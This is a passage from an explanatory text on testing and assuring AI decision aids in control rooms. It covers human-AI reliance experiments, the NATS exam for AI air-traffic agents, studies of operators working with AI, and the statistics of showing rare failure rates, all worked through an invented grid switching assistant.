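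1. Nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The historical data may reflect past discrimination, so agreement with them proves little.
2. Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the results.
3. Nobody should use a simulation without accountability. The record should show who commissioned it, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the body that commissioned it should not control the validation.

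Luo and colleagues had public policy in mind, but the conditions also fit a control room well. Participation is probably the most useful condition. The neighbour's operators could say within an hour whether the simulated control room does things they would never do, and fitting the simulator to logs would not reveal that as easily. The first condition could matter when a simulator includes customers. If past records show that some households put up with cuts in consumption, they may have done so because they had no way to object.

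A simulation can be useful before it meets a high standard of realism. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates a graduation ceremony with 12,278 people for a university's emergency planners. A small language model decides where each person wants to go and why, and a conventional program moves them through the crowd. While the simulation is running, the planners can change an announcement, close an exit or add a fire, then ask individual simulated people for their reasons. Five preparedness professionals tried it on three disaster scenarios and found weaknesses in their planning they had not recognised before. They also began to question their own assumptions when the simulated people behaved unexpectedly.

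The evidence comes from only five users and one ceremony, and the simulated crowd may well be wrong about how many people would run the wrong way. But if a planner discovers through the simulation that an announcement is ambiguous, they can confirm this by rereading the announcement, even if the crowd is inaccurate. There is no similar independent check for a forecast that 97 per cent of people will get out in time.

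The switching assistant's company could use a simulated neighbour in the same way. A language model could play the neighbour's control room in a few thousand simulated overloads, and the company could show the neighbour's real operators the ten cases in which the two sides made things worst for each other. The operators will reject some as unrealistic. If they recognise one as exactly what they did last winter, the company has found a real problem that it could not have found from its simulator score.

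## Testing operators and AI together in a simulator

Although a company can only guess how its neighbour's operators will behave, it can observe its own in a simulator. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, real people do the human part of a simulated task. For the switching assistant, an operator would sit at a copy of the control-room screens, monitor a simulated grid, and accept, change or refuse the assistant's proposals while researchers record what happens to the lines. The assurance case relies on these sessions to support its claim that operators refuse most bad proposals in time. However, many published experiments of this kind either don't use people who would do the real job or don't compare the results with those of the AI working alone.

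### Joint performance and its comparisons

Joint performance is how well a person and an AI do together, measured the same way as the performance of each alone. Testers can compare it with the person's performance alone to see whether the AI helps, and with the AI's alone to see whether the person helps. The strictest test is to compare it with the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for beating the person alone and "human-AI synergy" for beating both.

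The comparison that matters depends on the company's options. If the rules require an operator to approve every switching action, the company can't let the assistant run alone, so it should decide whether to install the assistant by comparing operators who use it with operators who work unaided. Testing the assistant alone is still useful because it shows whether operators do more good than harm when they refuse to approve its actions, and the test takes none of their time.

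### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 simulated overloads, each with a known right action. Operators working alone get 800 right, and the switching assistant alone gets 900. The invented counts below show what happens when they work together. For simplicity, overriding a wrong proposal always leads to the right action, and overriding a right proposal always leads to a wrong one.

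| | Operator follows the proposal | Operator overrides it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal right | 810 (right outcome) | 90 (wrong outcome) | 900 |
| Proposal wrong | 60 (wrong outcome) | 40 (right outcome) | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Together they get 850 right, which is better than the operators and worse than the assistant. The operators rescued 40 cases and spoiled 90.

Let $a$ be the share of proposals that are right, $u$ the share of right proposals that operators override, and $r$ the share of wrong proposals that they override. The team's share of right outcomes is

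$$a(1-u) + (1-a)\,r,$$

which exceeds $a$ only if $(1-a)\,r > a\,u$. With $a = 0.9$, operators who rescue 40 per cent of the wrong proposals can afford to spoil at most 4.4 per cent of the right ones. If the developers improve the assistant until 99 per cent of its proposals are right, the limit drops to 0.4 per cent. The better the assistant gets, the more precise the operators' refusals have to be, so a team can fall below its AI without anyone becoming careless.

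This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes on a grid are more serious than others. Suppose ten of the 100 wrong proposals would trip further lines, the operators catch nine of those ten, and their 90 needless overrides only cost money. The assistant alone would take ten dangerous actions, while the team would take one. The company should prefer the team even though the team is right less often, but the company would know this only if it had counted dangerous outcomes separately.

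In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. None of these figures measures whether people followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice. An 87 per cent agreement rate, as in the table above, could come from people judging the advice very well or not judging it at all.

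A newer approach records what the person would have done without the advice. "Relative AI reliance" measures how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" measures how often the person keeps their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases are little help in measuring the advice's influence. Under the older definition, a person who was already wrong and then received the same wrong advice counts as over-reliant, although the advice may have changed nothing.

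To use the newer measures, a tester must ask for a decision before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. In practice, an operator with five minutes to relieve a line will probably look at the proposal first. Committing to an answer may also make people think harder about the advice, so reliance could be better in these tests than in the control room. Raees and Papangelis list methods that force people to think among the few that helped in the experiments. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, nor did explanations based on examples or on features of the case. Harder tasks made reliance worse, which is a problem because operators most need help with difficult overloads.

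### What hundreds of experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

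The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the pool used the same procedure for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people managed 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI. Another reason is probably that a strong AI makes few mistakes for people to correct and many correct decisions that they might wrongly override.

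Most of that AI was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier pool. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. Much more capable AI has therefore not closed the gap, which may even have widened, though the two estimates overlap and come from different tasks.

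Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the stricter comparison. The other experiments never tested the AI alone, so they can't show whether the people added anything. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one control room. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

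The most useful finding for a control room is that combinations did better, against both yardsticks, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is how the switching assistant works. Instead, the assistant could search for switching actions and calculate their effects while the operator finds out what the neighbour is planning. The finding is only a correlation, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, but this division of labour is easy to test in a simulator.

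The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, whereas in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that explained its advice. Explanations might simply persuade people to follow the advice more often. That would improve results as long as the AI is usually right, but it wouldn't help anyone recognise a bad proposal.

### The NATS exam for AI agents

The closest thing to an official exam for an AI controller is what Carvell and colleagues call Machine Basic Training, an adapted version of the first course NATS gives its trainees. NATS instructors graded two AI agents on it. In the regulated trainee course, NATS assesses 39 objectives in practical exercises, grouped under six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. Controllers and instructors held 15 workshops over a year to decide which objectives made sense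 for a machine.

The agents could practise on the training exercises but not on the exam exercises, which NATS also hides from its trainees. Each exam consisted of three half-hour simulations. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A separate assessor then read all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass. The scheme has no fixed pass mark, and an isolated mistake seldom leads to a fail, though a pattern of errors can.

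The exercises ran in BluebirdDT, the digital twin for which NATS and its partners are building an assurance case, instead of the college's own simulator. If aircraft flew differently in the twin, a planned conflict could disappear or a new one arise, which would change the exam. The researchers therefore took logs of trainees' sessions, gave BluebirdDT the same instructions, and compared the aircraft's paths.

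| Exam exercise | Trainee sessions compared | Mean horizontal error (nautical miles) | Mean vertical error (feet) | Aircraft within the accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 | 32 | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 | 37 | 92.1% |

The accepted error was 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. The researchers checked the aircraft outside these limits by hand to make sure the larger errors neither created nor removed a conflict. This is good evidence that the agents took the same test as the trainees, but it doesn't show whether the simulated flights match those of real aircraft, because both sides of the comparison are simulators.

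To test whether instructors would grade consistently, the researchers replayed 19 half-hour scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. The average rank correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64, but it follows almost directly from the average correlation and so adds little evidence. Both values were far higher than those for randomly shuffled grades. The instructors broadly agreed on which runs were better but differed quite often on individual grades, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor. The instructors were as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees.

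The Hawk agent follows rules that its developers drew up from interviews with controllers and training materials. The Falcon agent plans a path for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the plans with an optimisation algorithm. Both took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after revisions.

| Agent and exam | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
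| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

In January, three aircraft under Hawk's control left the sector at the wrong height, one so far off that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers used these comments to make Hawk detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height. By then the developers had read detailed reports on the January runs, so the second exam was a slightly easier test of whether Hawk would cope with unfamiliar traffic.

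Hawk and Falcon failed on safety even though they kept all aircraft at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, when an aircraft needs to climb through the height of another on a crossing route, the fail-safe technique is to clear it to 1,000 feet below the other and let it continue only once the paths have crossed. Clearing it to climb all the way, expecting it to pass well behind, usually works, but the two may meet if the pilot responds late or the wind is stronger than forecast. The assessor counted six times when Hawk failed to ensure separation, plus one unsafe instruction, and found several such failures in Falcon's runs.

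A simulator that only checks distances would have passed both agents. The switching assistant's simulator has the same weakness, because it passes the substation split as if the neighbour will do nothing. An examiner trained like those at NATS would ask what happens if the neighbour opens a line, and fail the proposal because the first line could then overload. That is a strong reason for experts to watch the runs as well as read the scores.

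Expert graders may also favour what they recognise. Carvell and colleagues note that Hawk scored higher for controlling because its rules came from controllers, while Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. The graders' preference seems mostly justified. An unusual solution could be perfectly safe, but predictable behaviour makes it safer for a person to take over from the agent or control the sector next door.

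According to an interview with NATS's Richard Cannon in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with an instructor in real time during its exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon blames processing power rather than the agent's method. He may be right, but live traffic also runs in real time, so it was correct to fail the version that could keep up.

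### What the exam left out

The exam did not cover communication or human factors. The agents sent their instructions through a software interface, so they never had to speak to a pilot, understand a request over the radio or notice that a pilot had misheard. In real operations, controllers also negotiate with adjacent sectors about where and at what height each aircraft will cross, but the organisers fixed most of this coordination in advance and the agents only had to keep to it. Resolving a conflict by calling the next sector was explicitly out of scope.

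The "Satisfactory" grade for coordination therefore means much less than it appears to. Falcon earned it because its developers had built the agreed exit heights into its calculations as a requirement. It did not reach an agreement with anyone, and nobody on the other side changed their mind. The exam is a demanding test of how one agent handles traffic, but it leaves most of the multi-party task untested.

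The study's title calls it "human-in-the-loop" testing, but the people in it were examiners who watched and graded the agent. None of them shared control of the traffic with it or had to decide whether to accept its advice, so the study did not measure joint performance or reliance. An agent with top grades could still be hard to work with, for instance if its plans changed too often for a controller to follow.

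An earlier trial in the same project came closer to having controllers and AI work together. The journalists Karp and Iannotta report that an agent controlled recorded traffic in one sector over London, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's work. Their comments also improved the simulator, because they noticed aircraft arriving from implausible directions and a sector with the wrong shape. The Alan Turing Institute, a partner in the project, called the results promising, but that is too vague to show how well the controllers and the agent coordinated.

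### Ninety-two people in a simulated control room

To find out whether AI advice helps the person at the controls, experimenters have to give it to some people and withhold it from others. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, did this with a simulator of a chemical plant that makes formaldehyde. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, formed four groups of 23. Each group had everything the previous one had, plus one more aid:

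- Group 1 had the standard alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 2 also had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms.
- Group 3 read the procedures on screen.
- Group 4 also had an AI that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

Every participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control of a tank failed, and in the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The researchers analysed data from 87 people.

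The AI helped a great deal with the two easier faults. Group 4 reacted and recovered faster than group 3 in both and triggered fewer alarms. In the nitrogen failure, group 4 also set the controls more accurately and avoided more of the bad consequences. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that group 4 acknowledged more alarms. The share of people who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario.

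The researchers compared groups 1 and 2 and found that the much simpler alarm filter did reduce failures during the alarm flood. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the AI's effect on speed, because they made about 30 comparisons between those groups, and one or two would come out as significant by chance. Still, a company with a limited budget might sensibly fix its alarms before buying an AI.

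No group consisted of the AI alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students did better or worse than the AI would have done by itself. The researchers didn't build wrong advice into the scenarios, so the experiment shows that good advice speeds people up, but not whether they would have spotted bad advice. Group 4 also had all the other aids, so the results don't show how the AI would perform in a control room with badly organised alarms.

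The alarm-flood scenario also leaves out the field operator. The cooling fault can only be repaired on site, and the 18-minute limit is based on the assumption that a field operator will have finished by then. In a real plant, control room staff would be on the phone to that person, who might need 40 minutes.

### PRAETORIAN: the right people, but mostly their opinions

The European project PRAETORIAN put real staff from several organisations in the same exercise. Its security system combines warnings of cyber and physical attacks on linked infrastructures, predicts how the damage will spread (for example, from a power plant to a hospital) and recommends a joint response. *A human factor–centric validation of a security management system* (Piekert, Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues, 2025) reports four one-day exercises with 24 people from ports, airports, hospitals, power plants, a laboratory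 and rescue services.

The exercises took place by video conference. The organisers used slides to describe an attack step by step, asked participants how they would currently respond, and then demonstrated the relevant tool. Participants could log in and try some of it themselves. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
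| It will enhance my situation awareness | 4.13 |
| It provides helpful decision support | 4.04 |
| I would trust its information | 3.96 |
| It displays too much information | 3.13 |
| It is user-friendly | 3.00 |
| It is intuitive to use | 2.83 |
| It would fit easily into my current workflow | 2.71 |

The system scored 53.2 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, a result Piekert and colleagues describe as marginal but not yet unacceptable. The averages for the four exercises ranged from 42.5 to 64.6.

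The project had decided in advance that an average of 3, the neutral point, would count as success, which is a lenient standard. The rating for "user-friendly" averaged exactly 3. The statement about too much information missed the threshold, but the researchers still rated the goal of not overloading operators as partly met, because participants had received no training. Lack of training is a plausible explanation, but it would have been more convincing if the researchers had trained a second group and asked the same questions.

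These are opinions about a demonstration, and the study did not measure joint performance, such as whether staff with the system detected an attack sooner or responded better. Some participants rated tools that were not intended for them, and others watched a recording because of a strike. Piekert and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend realistic human-in-the-loop simulations as a later step.

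The comments are more valuable than the ratings. Some participants said that infrastructures should send messages to each other through a central contact point, not directly. Several pointed out that the exercise had them warn the public, which they have no authority to do. Students would not raise these points in an experiment, because they don't know who is allowed to contact whom. For a tool that several organisations will use together, a day of such conversations early in development is probably worthwhile, provided that nobody later presents the ratings as proof that the system works.

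### Which design answers which limit

The chemical plant experiment measured performance, but its participants were students. PRAETORIAN involved the right staff but only recorded their opinions. Raees and Papangelis found similar gaps in their 22 experiments, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI with staged advice. Better designs can address most of these problems, but each leaves some unsolved.

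| Limit | Design that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Students in place of operators | Recruit operators from the control room concerned | Few people, so only large effects show up |
| No figure for the AI alone | Run the AI on the same scenarios without people | Nothing, if the AI can act alone at all |
| Staged AI errors | Use the real assistant and mistakes it made in earlier tests, and keep them rare | Mistakes that nobody has seen yet |
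| A required answer before the advice | Also test the order of work used in the control room | Agreement is then hard to tell from influence |
| Short sessions | Repeat the sessions for weeks, with staggered starts and stops | Changes over years, such as loss of skill |
| Low stakes | Make the session part of an assessment that counts | A mistake still harms no customers |
| Missing parties | Invite the neighbour's operators and field crews | They know that it is an exercise |

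Staged errors are a problem mainly because they are too common. Suppose a two-hour session contains 40 AI proposals and the experimenters make ten of them bad. The operator soon learns that about a quarter of the proposals are wrong and checks each one carefully. In live use, perhaps one in 2,000 is dangerous. An operator who catches nine out of ten bad proposals in the session may do much worse after months without seeing any. Planting a single bad proposal late in a week of good ones would be more realistic, but each operator would then supply only one observation. With 20 operators, 18 catches would meet a target of nine in ten, and two more misses would lower the rate to eight in ten.

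Session length matters because people's behaviour changes as they get used to an assistant. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects at a given time $t$:

- The **global effect** $\tau_t$ compares people who have had assistance all along with people who have never had it.
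- The **immediate effect** $\delta_t$ compares people who get assistance for the first time at $t$ with people who have never had it.
- The **habituation effect** $\Delta_t$ compares people who have had assistance all along with people who get it for the first time at $t$.
- The **skilling effect** $\lambda_t$ compares people who lose assistance at $t$, having had it until then, with people who have never had it. A negative value means that they have become worse at working without it.

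It follows that

$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t.$$

Suppose operators handle 80 per cent of overloads correctly on their own, 88 per cent on their first day with the switching assistant, and 83 per cent after three months with it, while unaided operators stay at 80 per cent. The immediate effect is +8 percentage points, habituation is −5, and the global effect is +3. A one-day experiment would measure only the immediate effect, overstating the benefit after three months by 5 points.

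If an assistant helps at first and the benefit then fades, operators may have started approving or ignoring everything, and refresher training could help. Wang and Baiocchi also suggest offering assistance only on decisions where it helps most. If the assistant does harm at first and helps later, operators should get through the harmful period in a simulator before they use it on the grid.

Many trials decide at random, for each decision, whether the person sees the AI's advice. This design needs fewer participants because everyone contributes to both sides of the comparison, but people only partly get used to the AI. In the example, operators who had assistance for half of their decisions might lose 2.5 points to habituation instead of 5, if the loss grows in proportion to use. The trial would then show a benefit of 5.5 points, nearly twice the long-run benefit.

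Wang and Baiocchi propose an alternative called a "stepped double wedge". Some people always have assistance, some never do, some start without it and receive it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. With five periods this makes ten schedules, so a control room with 20 operators would have only about two people on each. Wang and Baiocchi concede that with few participants, a simple comparison between "always" and "never" may be better, although it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

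Their method also assumes that one person's decisions don't depend on whether a colleague has assistance. This is doubtful in a control room, where operators sit next to each other and hand over shifts. An unassisted operator who hears that the assistant recommended a split an hour ago has, in effect, received its advice. The company could limit this by assigning whole crews to the same schedule, but it would then have even fewer units to compare.

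Low stakes are the hardest limitation to remove. The NATS trainees' careers depended on their exam, and a company could create similar stakes by including the assistant in its operators' regular assessments. But operators might reasonably object to being graded on a tool that is still being tested. They may also become more cautious than usual, which would hide over-reliance on the assistant.

The most informative test of the switching assistant would probably be a joint session with the neighbouring control room. Operators from both rooms would work on one simulated grid, and the assistant would propose a substation split that looks harmless on one side of the border but causes trouble on the other. The researchers could count how often the operator phones the neighbour before accepting the split, and how often the neighbour answers before the line trips. They could then change the screen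 to mark every proposal that pushes power across the border, and count again.

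## How many trials it takes to rule out rare failures

A joint session with the neighbouring control room might cover 40 proposals. Even if all 40 turned out well, that would be weak evidence for the assurance case's claim that at most one in 10,000 consequential proposals is dangerous. A short calculation gives the number of trials the company needs, and it also underlies a 1990s argument that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates.

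### From zero failures to an upper bound

Suppose every live proposal has the same probability $p$ of being dangerous, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ proposals in a row are all harmless is then $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident, a tester rules out every value of $p$ that would have given such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value that survives satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

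$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Harmless proposals in a row | Time at ten a day | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Four days | 1 in 14 |
| 1,825 | Six months | 1 in 610 |
| 3,650 | One year | 1 in 1,200 |
| 29,956 | 8.2 years | 1 in 10,000 |

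Even a flawless six-month live test, the AI Act's initial limit outside a sandbox, is compatible with six dangerous proposals a year.

Even an assistant twice as safe as the claim requires, which makes one dangerous proposal in 20,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through the eight-year test without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 284,000.

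After one dangerous proposal, the bound rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so 30,000 proposals with one failure only support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 6,300. To get back to one in 10,000, the company would need about 47,400 proposals in total without a second failure, which would take 13 years. It also cannot plan the shorter test and switch to the longer one after a failure, because an assistant whose true rate is exactly one in 10,000 would then have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, compared with 5 per cent on the shorter test alone.

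### Correlated trials and software updates

Ten proposals on the same day often concern the same weather, outages and grid configuration. If they always succeeded or failed together, 30,000 proposals would amount to only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate would be one in 1,000.

If trials may not be independent, a longer failure-free run can even lower confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that makes yes/no safety decisions in a self-driving car. They calculated the lowest confidence in its reliability compatible with an assessor's evidence, when the assessor was unsure whether the trials were independent. As the failure-free run got longer, this confidence first rose and then fell towards zero. Failures may come in clusters, so software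 that fails too often overall can still run for a long time without failing while conditions are easy. A very long failure-free run eventually fits that explanation better than it fits occasional random failures. For the switching assistant, a few mild winters in a row could produce such a run.

Updates interrupt the count of trials. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. If the company updates the assistant every six months, it can collect at most 1,825 proposals for each version. To carry over the old count, the company must assume that the update did no harm, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

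*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents a method for testing an endless series of updates to AI trained by reinforcement learning. It divides a fixed error budget among all the tests, so that the chance of ever deploying an unsafe version stays small. The first test could have a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a bad version, the second 1.25 per cent and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. A poor simulator means the method needs more real data, but the guarantee still holds. Later versions need more trials because their share of the budget is smaller. With these shares and a test that simply counts harmless proposals, the switching assistant would need about 37,000 such proposals for its first version and 99,000 for its tenth.

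### The argument that testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems have much stricter targets than the switching assistant. Littlewood and Strigini list limits of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft, three seconds of downtime a year for a US air traffic control computer, and one failure in $10^{12}$ hours for a processor on urban trains. They argued that nobody could confirm such figures before deployment, as did Butler and Finelli (1993) in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

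A target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Software fails when particular combinations of events trigger design faults. An engineer can overload a steel beam to show that it has strength to spare, but software usually has no comparable measure of stress, so testers have to run it on inputs like those it will receive in use.

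**A test without failures supports claims only about a further period of similar length.** Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is only 50 per cent. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

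**No indirect evidence makes up the difference.** This premise needed the most work, because there are several candidates:

- Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent ones show up first. For one program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six removed bugs and found that developers would have to remove 23, the last of which would take 340,000 years to appear.
- Several teams can write the same program and let the versions vote. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough leads back to the original testing problem.
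- A good record by the developers is worth something, but after ten successful projects out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next one only an 11 in 12 chance.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that combining such evidence gives somewhat more confidence, but not nearly enough. They conclude only that nobody could know beforehand whether the systems were safe. Aviation's software certification standard reflected the same difficulty by setting no numerical limit on software errors.

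The arithmetic in the third premise is very hard to dispute, but it is less clear that the conclusion covers the switching assistant. The assistant's target works out at one dangerous proposal every 2.7 years, well within what Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. The company's main problem is collecting only ten observations a day. Butler and Finelli also grant that their argument does not apply to a slow system if testers can run it much faster than real time. At one second each, 30,000 proposals would take just over eight hours. However, this requires a simulator, because the real neighbour cannot react at a thousand times normal speed. Fast testing can establish how the assistant responds to its inputs, but it does not remove the risk of false clearance.

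### The same calculation for cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, this would take 12.5 years.

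| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For deaths, the same fleet would need 500 years to detect it.

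The required mileage depends mainly on how rare the event is, but the time needed to drive it also depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. A control room can't be duplicated, but 20 companies using the same assistant could pool 30,000 proposals in five months. They would have to assume that a dangerous proposal is equally likely in every control room, which is doubtful when each has different neighbours.

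Comparing the assistant with operators can be easier than meeting a fixed target. If, as supposed earlier, operators make one dangerous decision in 500 and the assistant makes one in 1,000, the company would have a better than 80 per cent chance of showing that the assistant is safer after about 10,500 proposals, which would take nearly three years. But it would also have to expect ten or eleven of those proposals to be dangerous.

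Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing needs support from simulation and other methods, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. They recommended pilot studies, and regulation designed from the start to change as evidence arrives.

### Prior evidence

A company usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference lets an assessor start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and update it as results come in. But if the prior is optimistic enough, the conclusion can depend almost entirely on the prior rather than on the test results. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who tests for only a thousand hours can claim a median of a million hours without failure only by believing that claim before testing begins.

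Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit this. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method takes the most pessimistic result from all the priors that fit them. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the assistant's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most $b$. In the worst case, the favourable belief sits exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ harmless proposals, the confidence in the claim is at least

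$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

If $b$ is one in 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs about 8,300 harmless proposals to reach 95 per cent, which takes 2.3 years instead of 8.2. Starting with 80 per cent confidence, it takes 4.7 years. Starting with 50 per cent, it takes nine, so prior evidence that weak saves no time.

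The gain therefore depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Years of experience with a very similar tool in the same control room might justify that figure. If it comes from simulator results, the company has assumed that those results transfer to live use, which is what the company was trying to show.

In the simple version above, a single dangerous proposal also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. This is because the favourable belief might have been that the assistant was perfect, which the proposal refutes. An assessor can avoid this by showing that no such tool has a failure rate below some practical minimum.

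Salako and Muhammad found that the type of failure matters too. Their software could raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. When they recorded only "one failure", a moderate amount of further clean operation seemed enough to restore confidence. When they separated the two types, restoring confidence took about a thousand times more clean operation in one case and was impossible in another. The company's log should therefore record whether the assistant proposed a bad action or failed to propose a necessary one.

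### Importance sampling

In a simulator, testers can make rare situations common and correct for this afterwards. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of a scenario and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, importance sampling estimates the failure rate as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the neighbour acts at the same moment as the operator in one scenario in 1,000, and the testers raise this to one in two. Each run in which both act at once then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 25 of the 1,000 runs fail, all of them runs in which both act at once, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 20,000. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 500,000 runs to find 25 failures.

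The testers still have to run many ordinary scenarios. This example included only about 500, so by the rule of three the failure rate in ordinary scenarios could be as high as 0.6 per cent, far above the estimate. Importance sampling saves effort if the testers have guessed correctly where the failures are.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to self-driving cars. It identifies the other vehicle most likely to cause trouble and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the rest of the traffic behaves normally.

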